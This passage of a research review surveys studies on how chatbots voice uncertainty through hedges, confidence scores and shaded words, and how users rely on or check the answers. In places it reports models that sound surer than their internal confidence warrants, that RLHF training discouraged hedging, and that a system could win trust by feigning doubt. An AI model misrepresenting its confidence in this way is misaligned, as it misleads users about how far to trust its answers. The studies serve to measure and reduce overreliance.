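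Participants' explanations suggest why the wordings might work differently. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5%, compared with 41.3%). A web search may seem more worthwhile to people who doubt the AI than to people who think nobody knows the answer.

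Hedging with "I" may also make a claim more persuasive. Kim and colleagues took their hedges from marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that people are more persuasive when they hedge in the first person ("I feel like") than impersonally ("It feels like"). Ulmer and colleagues survey research that found a similar effect with numbers, where people find "I am 60% certain" more engaging but "It is 60% certain" more trustworthy.

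### Politeness and self-protection

In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was common.

Hedges are also hard to interpret because people use them for reasons other than doubt. "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" is a gentle way to tell someone that they did. People hedge more when they speak to a boss, a teacher or a parent, and when the news is bad. They also hedge to protect themselves, because someone who says "I think the deadline is tomorrow" will get less blame if they're wrong than someone who says "I'm sure."

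Listeners know all this and correct for it. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although both conditions were equally common. A listener who suspects that the speaker is softening bad news has good reason to discount the hedge and take the claim more seriously.

People may adjust for a language model's hedges as they do for a person's, because the wording is the same, even though the model has no boss to placate. In Kim and colleagues' study, 102 of the 186 participants who saw hedges took them as intended, thinking that the AI had failed to find or make sense of the information it needed. But a few thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability, protect the system's reputation, or make it seem thoughtful. Others suspected a rule against giving medical advice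 without a caveat. A user who thinks "I'm not sure" is a legal formality has no reason to doubt that answer more than any other.

### The same doubt in another language

English readers broadly agree on which phrases express more certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on trivia answers with different openings.

| Opening of the answer | People who relied on it |
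|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These differences are far larger than any in the medical experiment, where the hedges came with a full answer and links. They show how people read the phrase when they have little other information.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether people interpret expressions of uncertainty the same way in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each language, such as what the capital of Malawi is. Under each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's response, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the response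 or look up the answer later. Because the same people took the test in both languages, a difference in their choices is unlikely to come from one group being more trusting than another.

German and French hedges worked about as well as English ones, but Japanese hedges didn't. People relied more on answers in Japanese than in English, whether the marker of confidence was weak, moderate or strong. For strong markers such as "I'm certain", the reliance rate was 78.9% in Japanese and 66.3% in English.

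Rathi and colleagues connect this to ordinary usage. Earlier linguistic research found that Japanese speakers routinely soften statements with "I think" or "maybe", so a softened statement in Japanese is close to a plain one. Some of the gap may also come from how the researchers sorted the phrases. Raters in each language graded them by strength, which put the Japanese for "I think it is X" in the weak group and the English "I believe it is X" in the moderate one. A reader who finds the Japanese phrase fairly confident may simply disagree with that grading.

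A model that hedges more in Japanese doesn't necessarily protect its Japanese users better. Rathi and colleagues estimated the danger from strongly worded answers by multiplying how often they are wrong by how often people rely on them. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the result is about 7.5% in English (11.3% × 66.3%) and about 11.7% in Japanese (14.9% × 78.9%). These estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. They also assume that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, since participants never saw the answers. And they leave out hedged answers, which made up most of GPT-4o's output in Japanese.

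### When a hedge raises trust

So far, people have mostly relied less on answers worded with more doubt. But Xu, Song and Lee (2025) found in *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* that people trusted an AI most when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. They had 156 people play Codenames, a game about guessing which words a clue refers to, with help from a simulated language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. People who got the medium level were also more satisfied and played better than those who got low or high. All three results held whether the AI was more or less accurate.

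In the trivia experiment, by contrast, reliance kept rising with expressed certainty, but people were making a different kind of judgment. Someone who sees "I'm not sure, maybe it's" next to "I am certain it's" will naturally prefer the second, whereas someone who spends a whole game with one adviser is judging the adviser. Ulmer and colleagues summarise research showing that confident human speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge survives mistakes better. This may explain the Codenames result, if moderate doubt made the AI's errors easier to forgive.

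Adding hedges to make users warier may, up to a point, make them more trusting instead. This did no visible harm in the game, since the same people also played better. But the extra trust didn't depend on the AI being accurate, so a system could gain it by feigning doubt. Kim and colleagues warn that bad actors could use hedges to make false claims more persuasive. This risk matters more when a chatbot is arguing for an opinion than when it is looking up a fact.

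Their own data show that trust and reliance can be only loosely connected. People who saw impersonal hedges accepted somewhat fewer of the system's wrong answers than people who saw no hedges, but showed no sign of trusting it less. They rated its trustworthiness at 4.00 out of 5, against 3.90 for people who saw no hedges, a difference small enough to be chance.

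## Hedges that follow the model's own confidence

In the experiments so far, researchers chose which answers to hedge, either at random or by using the answer key. A chatbot has no answer key, so it can only hedge the answers that its own confidence estimate marks as doubtful. Its hedges therefore depend on how good that estimate is and how closely the wording follows it.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence in its answers is conveyed to readers. They recruited 301 people in the US. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. On the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it chose from the four options. On trivia, the researchers showed the model its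 own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model gave to "true".

Participants never saw these numbers. Each of them read 40 questions with the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. On the exam questions, they then gave an answer of their own. The researchers had picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. (GPT-4o mini got 85% right on a larger sample of trivia.)

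Both gaps compare the model's confidence with readers' confidence in the model. The calibration gap is the difference in how well each matches the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. The first two rows in each half of this table show the gaps for the models' default explanations.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
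|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination (AUC, higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| **Expected calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
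| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

Readers of the default explanations did little better than guessing (0.5) at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence distinguished them fairly well. Readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. In a second round of experiments, the researchers had the models write long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers' AUC for spotting errors was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

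### Matching the words to the confidence

In the same round, Steyvers and colleagues also told the models to write each explanation as if they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal confidence was. Readers' estimates followed the wording closely. To see what would happen if the wording also followed the model's confidence, they reanalyzed only the ratings where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and "sure" explanations when it was above 75%.

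In the remaining ratings, the discrimination gap was smaller than with default explanations, by about a third for PaLM 2, by half for GPT-4o mini and by two-thirds for GPT-3.5. The calibration gap also narrowed for the two models tested on exam questions, and readers of GPT-4o mini's explanations ended up slightly better calibrated than the model.

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers scored 0.649, still better than 0.589. The instruction to sound unsure could also change an explanation's content as well as its hedge. One "not sure" explanation, for a physics question about colliding carts, ended by naming a different option as correct, which would make any reader doubtful. But the gaps narrowed by similar amounts when 81 more people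 read default explanations that the model had merely reworded to sound more or less sure.

The better estimates didn't make participants' own answers to the exam questions more accurate, even where the wording matched the model's confidence. Across the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell which answers were doubtful but had no better answer to give, so they didn't meet the last of the four conditions in the opening section.

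### Perfectly placed and self-placed hedges

Poelitz and colleagues tested hedges on people who could do more than accept the AI's choice. In their puzzle, a person describes a patterned piece, and an AI (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) picks one of 24 pieces and places it on a board that the person cannot see. The 210 participants read recordings of such games and responded to the AI's messages as if they were the person describing the pieces. They could accept a placement, ask the AI to undo or explain it, or give a clearer instruction, but their choices didn't affect the recorded game. The AI had picked the right piece on about 36% of the turns.

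One group of about 42 people read the AI's original messages, which were often vague. Other groups read messages that also described the piece the AI had picked. Depending on the group, these messages had no hedges, hedges on about half of the wrong turns and none of the right ones, or hedges based on the model's own estimate of its confidence.

To get that estimate, the researchers asked the model in a separate request to assign probabilities to the 24 pieces. They calculated the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th piece. Entropy is 0 when one piece has all the probability, about 0.69 when two pieces share it equally, and about 1.39 when four do. A hedge appeared whenever entropy was above 1.34, a threshold set so that hedges would be about as common as errors.

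| Messages that people read | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | How confident the AI sounded (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| With description and perfectly placed hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| With description and self-placed hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |

Both kinds of hedge made the AI sound about equally unsure, so people noticed the doubt either way, but they responded well only when the hedges were in the right places. If a correct response means accepting a right placement or challenging a wrong one, these rates imply about 56 correct responses per 100 turns with descriptions alone, 67 with perfectly placed hedges and 54 with hedges the model placed itself.

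The turn-by-turn results show where self-placed hedges went wrong, though they rest on few turns. Perfectly placed hedges marked 36 wrong turns, and the drop in acceptance described in the previous section (59% to 34%) was statistically significant (p = 0.014). The model's own estimate marked 42 turns, 29 wrong and 13 right. Acceptance of the 29 errors fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Acceptance of the 13 right turns fell from 87% to 49%, but the researchers did not test this drop separately. Across all right turns, hedged or not, acceptance fell by 18 percentage points, which just missed significance (p = 0.09). Acceptance of errors that the model failed to hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%.

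Poelitz and colleagues conclude that self-placed hedges can do more harm than good, but their data firmly support only the narrower claim that self-placed hedges are worse than perfect ones. People accepted right placements more often than wrong ones by 37 percentage points with perfect hedges, 21.5 points with descriptions alone, and 10 points with self-placed hedges. Self-placed hedges did significantly worse than perfect hedges, but not significantly worse than descriptions alone (p = 0.14).

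The hedges in this study were also unusually poor. The AI was wrong on about 64% of the turns, so hedges placed at random would have fallen on errors about 64% of the time. Hedges based on the model's own estimate fell on errors 69% of the time, but 42 turns are too few to distinguish that from luck. The estimate had an AUC of 0.5 on the study's turns, no better than chance, although it reached 0.65 on a larger set of 554 placements. The models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had AUCs of about 0.75 or higher, which helps explain why doubt that followed the model's confidence was informative there but not here.

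### Errors the model is sure of

In the puzzle, the AI's uncertainty responded to only one source of error, which was part of the trouble. As Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77% and entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77. But when they added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% and entropy barely changed. The model often moved probability from the right piece to a single lookalike instead of dividing it among the similar pieces, and its confidence in the lookalike was almost as high. A hedge based on entropy would miss most errors of this kind.

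On factual questions, model confidence is usually more informative, but far from perfect. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results and found that most AUC values were between 0.70 and 0.85. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.75 and gets 75 of 100 questions right. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that hedges 15 of the 25 errors will also hedge about 18 of the 75 right answers. More than half of the hedges would be on right answers, and ten errors would have no hedge.

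Yona and colleagues calculate that a model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure has to withhold many right answers. In their simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.71 is wrong on 25% of questions, and cutting that to 5% means withholding 52% of its right answers. They recommend "faithful uncertainty", in which the model answers anyway and hedges as much as its internal confidence warrants, so that users get both the information and the doubt. A faithful hedge means that the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again, so a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer can be faithful without hedging.

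The puzzle results suggest that hedging doesn't entirely prevent the loss of right answers that comes with withholding. People may reject a right answer when they see a hedge on it, as they seem to have done on the 13 turns where the answer was right. How many right answers hedging preserves depends on whether people can check them instead.

Confident errors can also make people worse at using later hedges. In one part of *Relying on the Unreliable*, people played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up instead. They saw how they had done after each round. When the AI sounded sure of every right answer and unsure of every wrong one, people chose well 97% of the time.

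In another group, the AI sounded sure of five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. From then on it hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, but people chose well in only 86% of the later rounds. They also relied on hedged answers more often than people in a separate group without feedback (9%, compared with 3%). In a group where the AI instead hedged five right answers, people chose well in 98% of the later rounds. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers removed the worst-scoring fifth to screen out careless participants, so the scores are probably too high. If the contrast holds up, though, a chatbot that is sometimes sure and wrong does more lasting harm than one that sometimes hedges needlessly.

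### Why chatbots leave out hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable* also recorded how rarely chatbots expressed doubt in 2023. The researchers gave exam questions to nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers contained any phrase of certainty or doubt. With prompts designed to bring out such phrases, six of the nine used significantly more phrases of certainty than of doubt, and 47% of the answers that sounded certain were wrong.

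The researchers traced this largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People choose the better of two replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Models without this training used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, while models with it used more phrases of certainty. One publicly available reward model scored plain answers 4.03 on average, answers with phrases of certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86.

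The human raters disliked hedging, but they didn't prefer answers that sounded certain to plain ones. In four public sets of human choices, they chose plain text 9% more often than text with phrases of certainty. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with phrases of certainty. These differences are modest, and because raters were comparing whole replies, the hedged ones may have been worse in other ways too. The reward model's scores are better evidence of a penalty for the hedge itself, since the researchers tested the model on short openings such as "I think it's".

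A chatbot that has learned not to express doubt will sound sure to its users even if it never says it is sure. In the same paper, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two more reasons why models give overconfident explanations. People tend to prefer longer, more detailed replies, so training on their choices may encourage the length that made readers overconfident. A model also writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so it may produce the text that best fits that answer even if the choice was close.

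### How faithfully newer models express doubt

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on whether their wording matched their internal confidence. For each claim in a reply, they measured confidence by generating 20 more replies and checking how many supported the claim. Another language model then rated how decisive the claim sounded, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score for a reply with N claims is

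F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisivenessₙ − confidenceₙ|.

The reply "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" makes two claims. Suppose the first has a decisiveness and a confidence of 1, and the second has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.4, so the score, which is one minus the average gap, is 0.8. The reply loses points because "possibly" conveys less confidence than the model has in the birth year.

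The models' hedges matched their own confidence poorly, and asking them to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Prompting them to reflect on their confidence worked better, raising scores by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting replies 83% of the time. Some methods for matching confidence to accuracy made the wording less faithful to the model's confidence.

A model could fail this test and still be useful if it used hedges consistently in its own way. If "perhaps" always went with a confidence of 80%, users could learn what it meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They calculated each model's average confidence for each phrase it used and found that the averages were close together, so the choice of hedge conveyed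 little. The phrases also changed meaning between tasks. For GPT-5, predicting confidence from the phrase gave an average error of 0.11 within one set of questions and 0.26 when Liu and Cohan applied the same meanings to another set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12.

Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly stable order across tasks, but largely because hedged sentences ranked differently from unhedged ones. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation between one task's ranking and another's fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, one of the larger open models. Users of these models would do better to notice whether an answer is hedged at all than to compare "possibly" with "probably".

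Liu and Cohan told the models to use a hedge when uncertain, an instruction ordinary users rarely give. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested models without that instruction. They gave 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a clear version and a version with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

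Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56). When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the questions. They answered the rest and got 52% wrong, compared with 39% for the clear versions. Yet they hedged wrong answers to the incomplete questions only slightly more often (27%, compared with 22%), and that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and the request to be concise may have discouraged hedging.

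Yona and colleagues cite two studies in which reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, expressed their confidence better. But Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared models before and after reasoning training and found that the training alone didn't bring the wording of the steps closer to internal confidence. The prompts from *MetaFaith* mostly failed to help as well. On a set of very hard expert questions, a small DeepSeek model got 6% right, but its reasoning still scored 0.68 out of 1 for decisiveness. The three measures of internal confidence often disagreed about the same reasoning, so any single faithfulness score should be treated with caution.

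A model whose wording misrepresents its confidence may still have the information needed to correct it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy can be read from a direction in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes. Stated confidence depends on another direction, almost at right angles to the first (cosine below 0.04), so it can change with almost no change in the accuracy estimate. The researchers substantially reduced calibration error by adjusting stated confidence to match the estimate.

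Without access to the model's internals, users and app designers have to ask the model how sure it is, and the reply depends partly on how they ask. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a prompt's tone can raise stated confidence without making it more informative. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), rewording the request without changing its meaning can move the score for the same answer across a decision threshold. The paper recommends using confidence to decide which claims to check against outside sources. If a right answer then carries a misplaced hedge, the user spends some time checking it but still has the answer.

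## Marking uncertain words and reasoning steps

A chatbot's answer may contain one false claim among several paragraphs of true ones. A score or hedge for the whole answer doesn't show where the error might be. If a display marked the doubtful words or reasoning steps, people could check only those.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether people do. They gave 192 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions, in a format borrowed from Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedges, with links to sources and a panel for searching the web. Participants had used chatbots before, and none worked in medicine. The questions were hard for them. One asked whether the US drug regulator has approved spironolactone for treating acne (it hasn't, though doctors prescribe it for that). GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had written the answers in advance,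 and four of the eight were wrong. Everyone read the same answers, but each of four groups of 48 people saw a different display of uncertainty.

One group saw no uncertainty score. Another saw a single score for each answer, which the researchers got by asking the model to state its uncertainty as a percentage. They displayed the score as a red bar beneath the text.

A third group saw uncertainty scores on reasoning steps. The researchers had the model split each answer into a central claim and a list of arguments for or against it, and give each one an uncertainty score. They adjusted these scores with a method from earlier research and drew the result as a diagram of linked boxes.

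The last group saw individual words shaded red, with darker red for more uncertainty. A slider let people hide the shading on words whose uncertainty was below a level they chose. To score each word, the researchers averaged token probabilities as in the opening section, but over the word instead of the whole answer, and subtracted the result from 1. These scores measure uncertainty about wording, so a word may score high because "often" and "frequently" were about equally probable, even when the model's uncertainty about the fact is low.

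### More agreement with shading, less checking with step scores

| | No display | One score per answer | Scores on steps | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Right answers accepted | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | no significant drop | 31.8% | no significant drop |
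| Searched the web | 34.2% | no significant drop | 24.7% | no significant drop |
| Reported relying on the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 63.5% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

(These are estimates from the paper's statistical models. Its raw averages differ by a few points; for example, they put acceptance of wrong answers with no display at 47.2%.)

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading words raised agreement with the AI by 5.6 percentage points, and by almost the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. Because the AI was right half the time, the gains and losses cancelled out. If the AI had been right on 90% of questions, the same acceptance rates would have led people to answer about 84% correctly with shading and 79% without, even though they would have accepted more of the AI's errors with shading.

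The rise in agreement was barely statistically significant. The researchers compared three displays with the control group on about ten outcomes, and with that many comparisons, one or two would probably be significant by chance.

The evidence that step scores reduced checking is somewhat stronger, because link clicks, web searches and people's own reports all suggest that people checked less. The paper describes the click figures as shares of questions, but one interval in its raw table extends above 100%, so they may be clicks per question. In either case, clicking fell by about 43%.

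Step scores and whole-answer scores also made people less confident in their own answers. It is unclear whether any display changed their confidence in the AI. In the main analysis, the groups did not differ significantly and the step-score group had the lowest average, but in a follow-up analysis in the same paper, that group had the highest.

### How a display of doubt can replace checking

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram of steps as a form of "internal verification". It showed the case for the answer, some objections, and a score for each part. Reading this feels like checking, and it takes time that people might otherwise spend on the links. The four groups didn't differ significantly in time per question, which fits this explanation. In the survey afterwards, 12 people in the step-score group explained why they hadn't checked the answers, compared with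 5 in the group that saw one score and 4 in the group that saw shaded words. One wrote that the AI tool had summarized "all key information".

But the same model had written the answer, the arguments and the scores, so the diagram gave readers no outside evidence. People could miss the error in the answer about spironolactone, for example. The argument for it was that the drug lowers the hormones that contribute to acne, which is a good reason to prescribe it but has no bearing on whether a regulator approved it. One of the links under the answer was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and "off-label" means that the regulator has not approved that use. Someone who knew the term could have spotted the error by glancing at the list of sources.

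People with step scores checked less, but their accuracy was only about one point lower than that of people with no display. Each group made just 384 decisions, though, so chance could hide a loss of about seven points. People with step scores were also fairly selective about when to search, doing so on 33.9% of questions when the AI was wrong and 15.7% when it was right, while people with no display showed no clear difference. Most of the drop in searching therefore seems to have come on right answers, where a search is least likely to change anything. Link clicks fell on wrong answers too.

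Searching may not have helped much on these questions. One participant reported carefully verifying the information and being very confident, but got half the answers right. If people can't interpret what they find, a display that discourages them from searching does them little harm. It would do more harm on questions that a quick look at a source would settle.

The experiment also can't show that the scores themselves reduced checking. The displays differed in how they estimated uncertainty and in their visual format, and only the step-score group saw the arguments laid out in a diagram. A group that saw the diagram without scores might have clicked just as little. The researchers reasonably argue that each level of detail calls for its own method and format in practice, but this makes finer detail only one possible cause of the differences.

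### Were the scores any good?

The researchers wanted to test uncertainty as current systems might show it, so they didn't choose answers for the quality of their scores. They suggest that overconfident scores may be one reason accuracy didn't improve. Better-calibrated scores could have different effects.

But the single scores were more useful than this suggests. The model gave its four wrong answers uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of its right answers 52%, 21% and 7%. The wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer from this list. A person who rejected every answer scored above 50% and accepted the others would have got five of these seven questions right.

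People who saw those scores got 61.7% right overall, the lowest figure of any group. Compared with people who saw no display, they accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones. These differences could be due to chance. Some people may also have mistaken "Uncertainty: 87%" for a good grade, although everyone had first completed a tutorial and comprehension questions. Several participants complained that they couldn't tell where the scores came from. Others noticed that the scores didn't always match the quality of the answers, and became less willing to rely on them.

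### Improbable words and wrong words

An older experiment with computer code shows why shading improbable words may help so little. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short tasks, each with a flawed attempt by Codex, OpenAI's 2022 code-writing model. Each programmer did one task with no marks, one with improbable tokens marked, and one with marks on the tokens that other programmers were likely to change.

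To find the tokens likely to need editing, the researchers had nine other programmers repair the same code beforehand, six per task. They marked any token that at least four of the six had changed. For the other version, they marked tokens with a probability below 0.694, which marked almost the same amount of text (205 characters, compared with 203).

| | No marks | Improbable tokens marked | Tokens likely to need editing marked |
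|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests that the finished code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked tokens that programmers changed | n/a | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| The same tokens, changed when unmarked | n/a | 23.2% | 46.5% |

Programmers worked significantly faster with marks on likely edits than with marks on improbable tokens. The differences in tests passed follow the same order but could be due to chance. The last two rows show that programmers changed a likely edit much more often when it was marked, while marking an improbable token hardly changed what they did with it.

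In one task, the program had to write a number in base 7, and Codex's version added a stray zero to every result. The marks on improbable tokens highlighted correct keywords such as "if" and "return". There are many acceptable ways to begin a line of code, so the model gives each a fairly low probability. The marks based on editing highlighted only the zero.

But marks based on repairs to the same code are close to an answer key, like the perfectly placed hedges in the puzzle experiment. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has repaired yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training such a predictor on records of what programmers change. People most need warnings about errors so plausible that nobody fixes them, but as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, the predictor won't mark these errors because the records contain no sign of them.

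Marks also can't show what is missing. In the base 7 task, deleting the zero was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed on a special case that needed separate handling. Three of the nine programmers who saw the zero marked made that mistake, as did three of the ten who saw improbable tokens marked and two of the eleven who saw no marks. The marks don't seem to have caused the mistake, but they didn't prevent it.

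Marking improbable words in prose has also had little benefit, even where it made people warier. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people, about a hundred of whom saw advice from GPT-4o with improbable words marked. Words with a probability below about 37% were marked in strong red, and those between about 37% and 61% in a lighter pink. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw the advice, and answered again. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, the marks cut acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 38%. They also cut acceptance of right advice from 66% to 52%, though that drop could be due to chance. Accuracy didn't change significantly.

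Shading therefore lowered reliance in this experiment and raised it in the medical one. Bo and colleagues had people answer first and asked them not to look anything up, so their participants already had their own answers when they saw the model's. Most people in the medical experiment probably started with no firm view. The difference could also come from the particular questions, since there were only two logic questions and eight medical ones.

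### When marks do send people back to check

In one experiment, marked figures prompted people to check, and they made better decisions as a result. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), later published as *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 120 people used a search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 to choose which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain answers. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable measurements in green.

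The tool was mostly accurate for the first two pairs, but its first reply about the third often contained a wrong measurement to which it had assigned a low probability. On that pair, 26% of people chose correctly with plain answers, 53% with red marks and 58% with red and green marks. The marks worked by prompting people to ask again. Among people who asked for the full comparison in their first query, 2 of 19 with plain answers asked a meaningful follow-up, compared with 15 of 31 with marks. On the second pair, where the answers were mostly right, 5 of 24 people with marks followed up, so the marks caused little needless checking.

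The researchers had set up the task so that marks could help. They gave the tool the true measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair, so asking again usually corrected the error. An ordinary chatbot may repeat the same mistake when asked again. The errors also had low probabilities, so the marks fell on them, and each mark was on a specific number that people could ask about. People saw and understood the marks, so the experiment met all the conditions in the opening section. In the medical experiment, by contrast, a shaded word might not be part of any error, and people who did look further often couldn't settle the question.

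### What people take a mark to mean

Partial marking can also mislead readers about the text it leaves unmarked. Several of the programmers said they took unmarked code to be correct. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may reasonably infer that unmarked text has passed a check when nobody has checked it. The danger is greatest for false claims that a model repeats every time it answers, since these can get the lowest uncertainty scores. Readers' trust in unmarked text may be why shading raised agreement in the medical experiment, where Villavicencio and colleagues describe word-level cues as a form of "local reassurance".

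People can read a high confidence score in the same way. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about "factuality indicators", their term for confidence scores, source icons and similar aids. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another would use the score to decide how much research to do, so the same 85% could prompt this user to check an answer that the other would accept unchecked.

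The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Nearly 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time but not always, most often by searching online or reading the sources the chatbot provided. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. Yet 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident in its answer to a health question.

In a much larger experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Each person was randomly assigned a right or wrong answer. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had source icons, a label or speech bubble stating high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), or icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". Participants rated the answer's accuracy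 from 1 to 5.

| | Average rating of accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.78 |
| Wrong answers | 3.63 |
| Answers marked as high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers marked as low confidence | 3.62 |

People noticed the indicators, but a low-confidence mark lowered the average rating by only 0.15 points. They rated wrong answers, such as advice to water a snake plant every day, well above the middle of the scale, even though some of these answers carried a warning. Warren and colleagues suggest that the indicators worked less well on medical questions, but they found no significant difference between topics in how much stated confidence affected perceived accuracy.

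Participants had no decision to make and nothing they could check, so the experiment can't show whether marking uncertainty would have led them to check a source. The only test of whether the indicators' influence lasted came when the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when it was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong, and the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust in the chatbot.

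## Hedged and assertive messages that argue for a position

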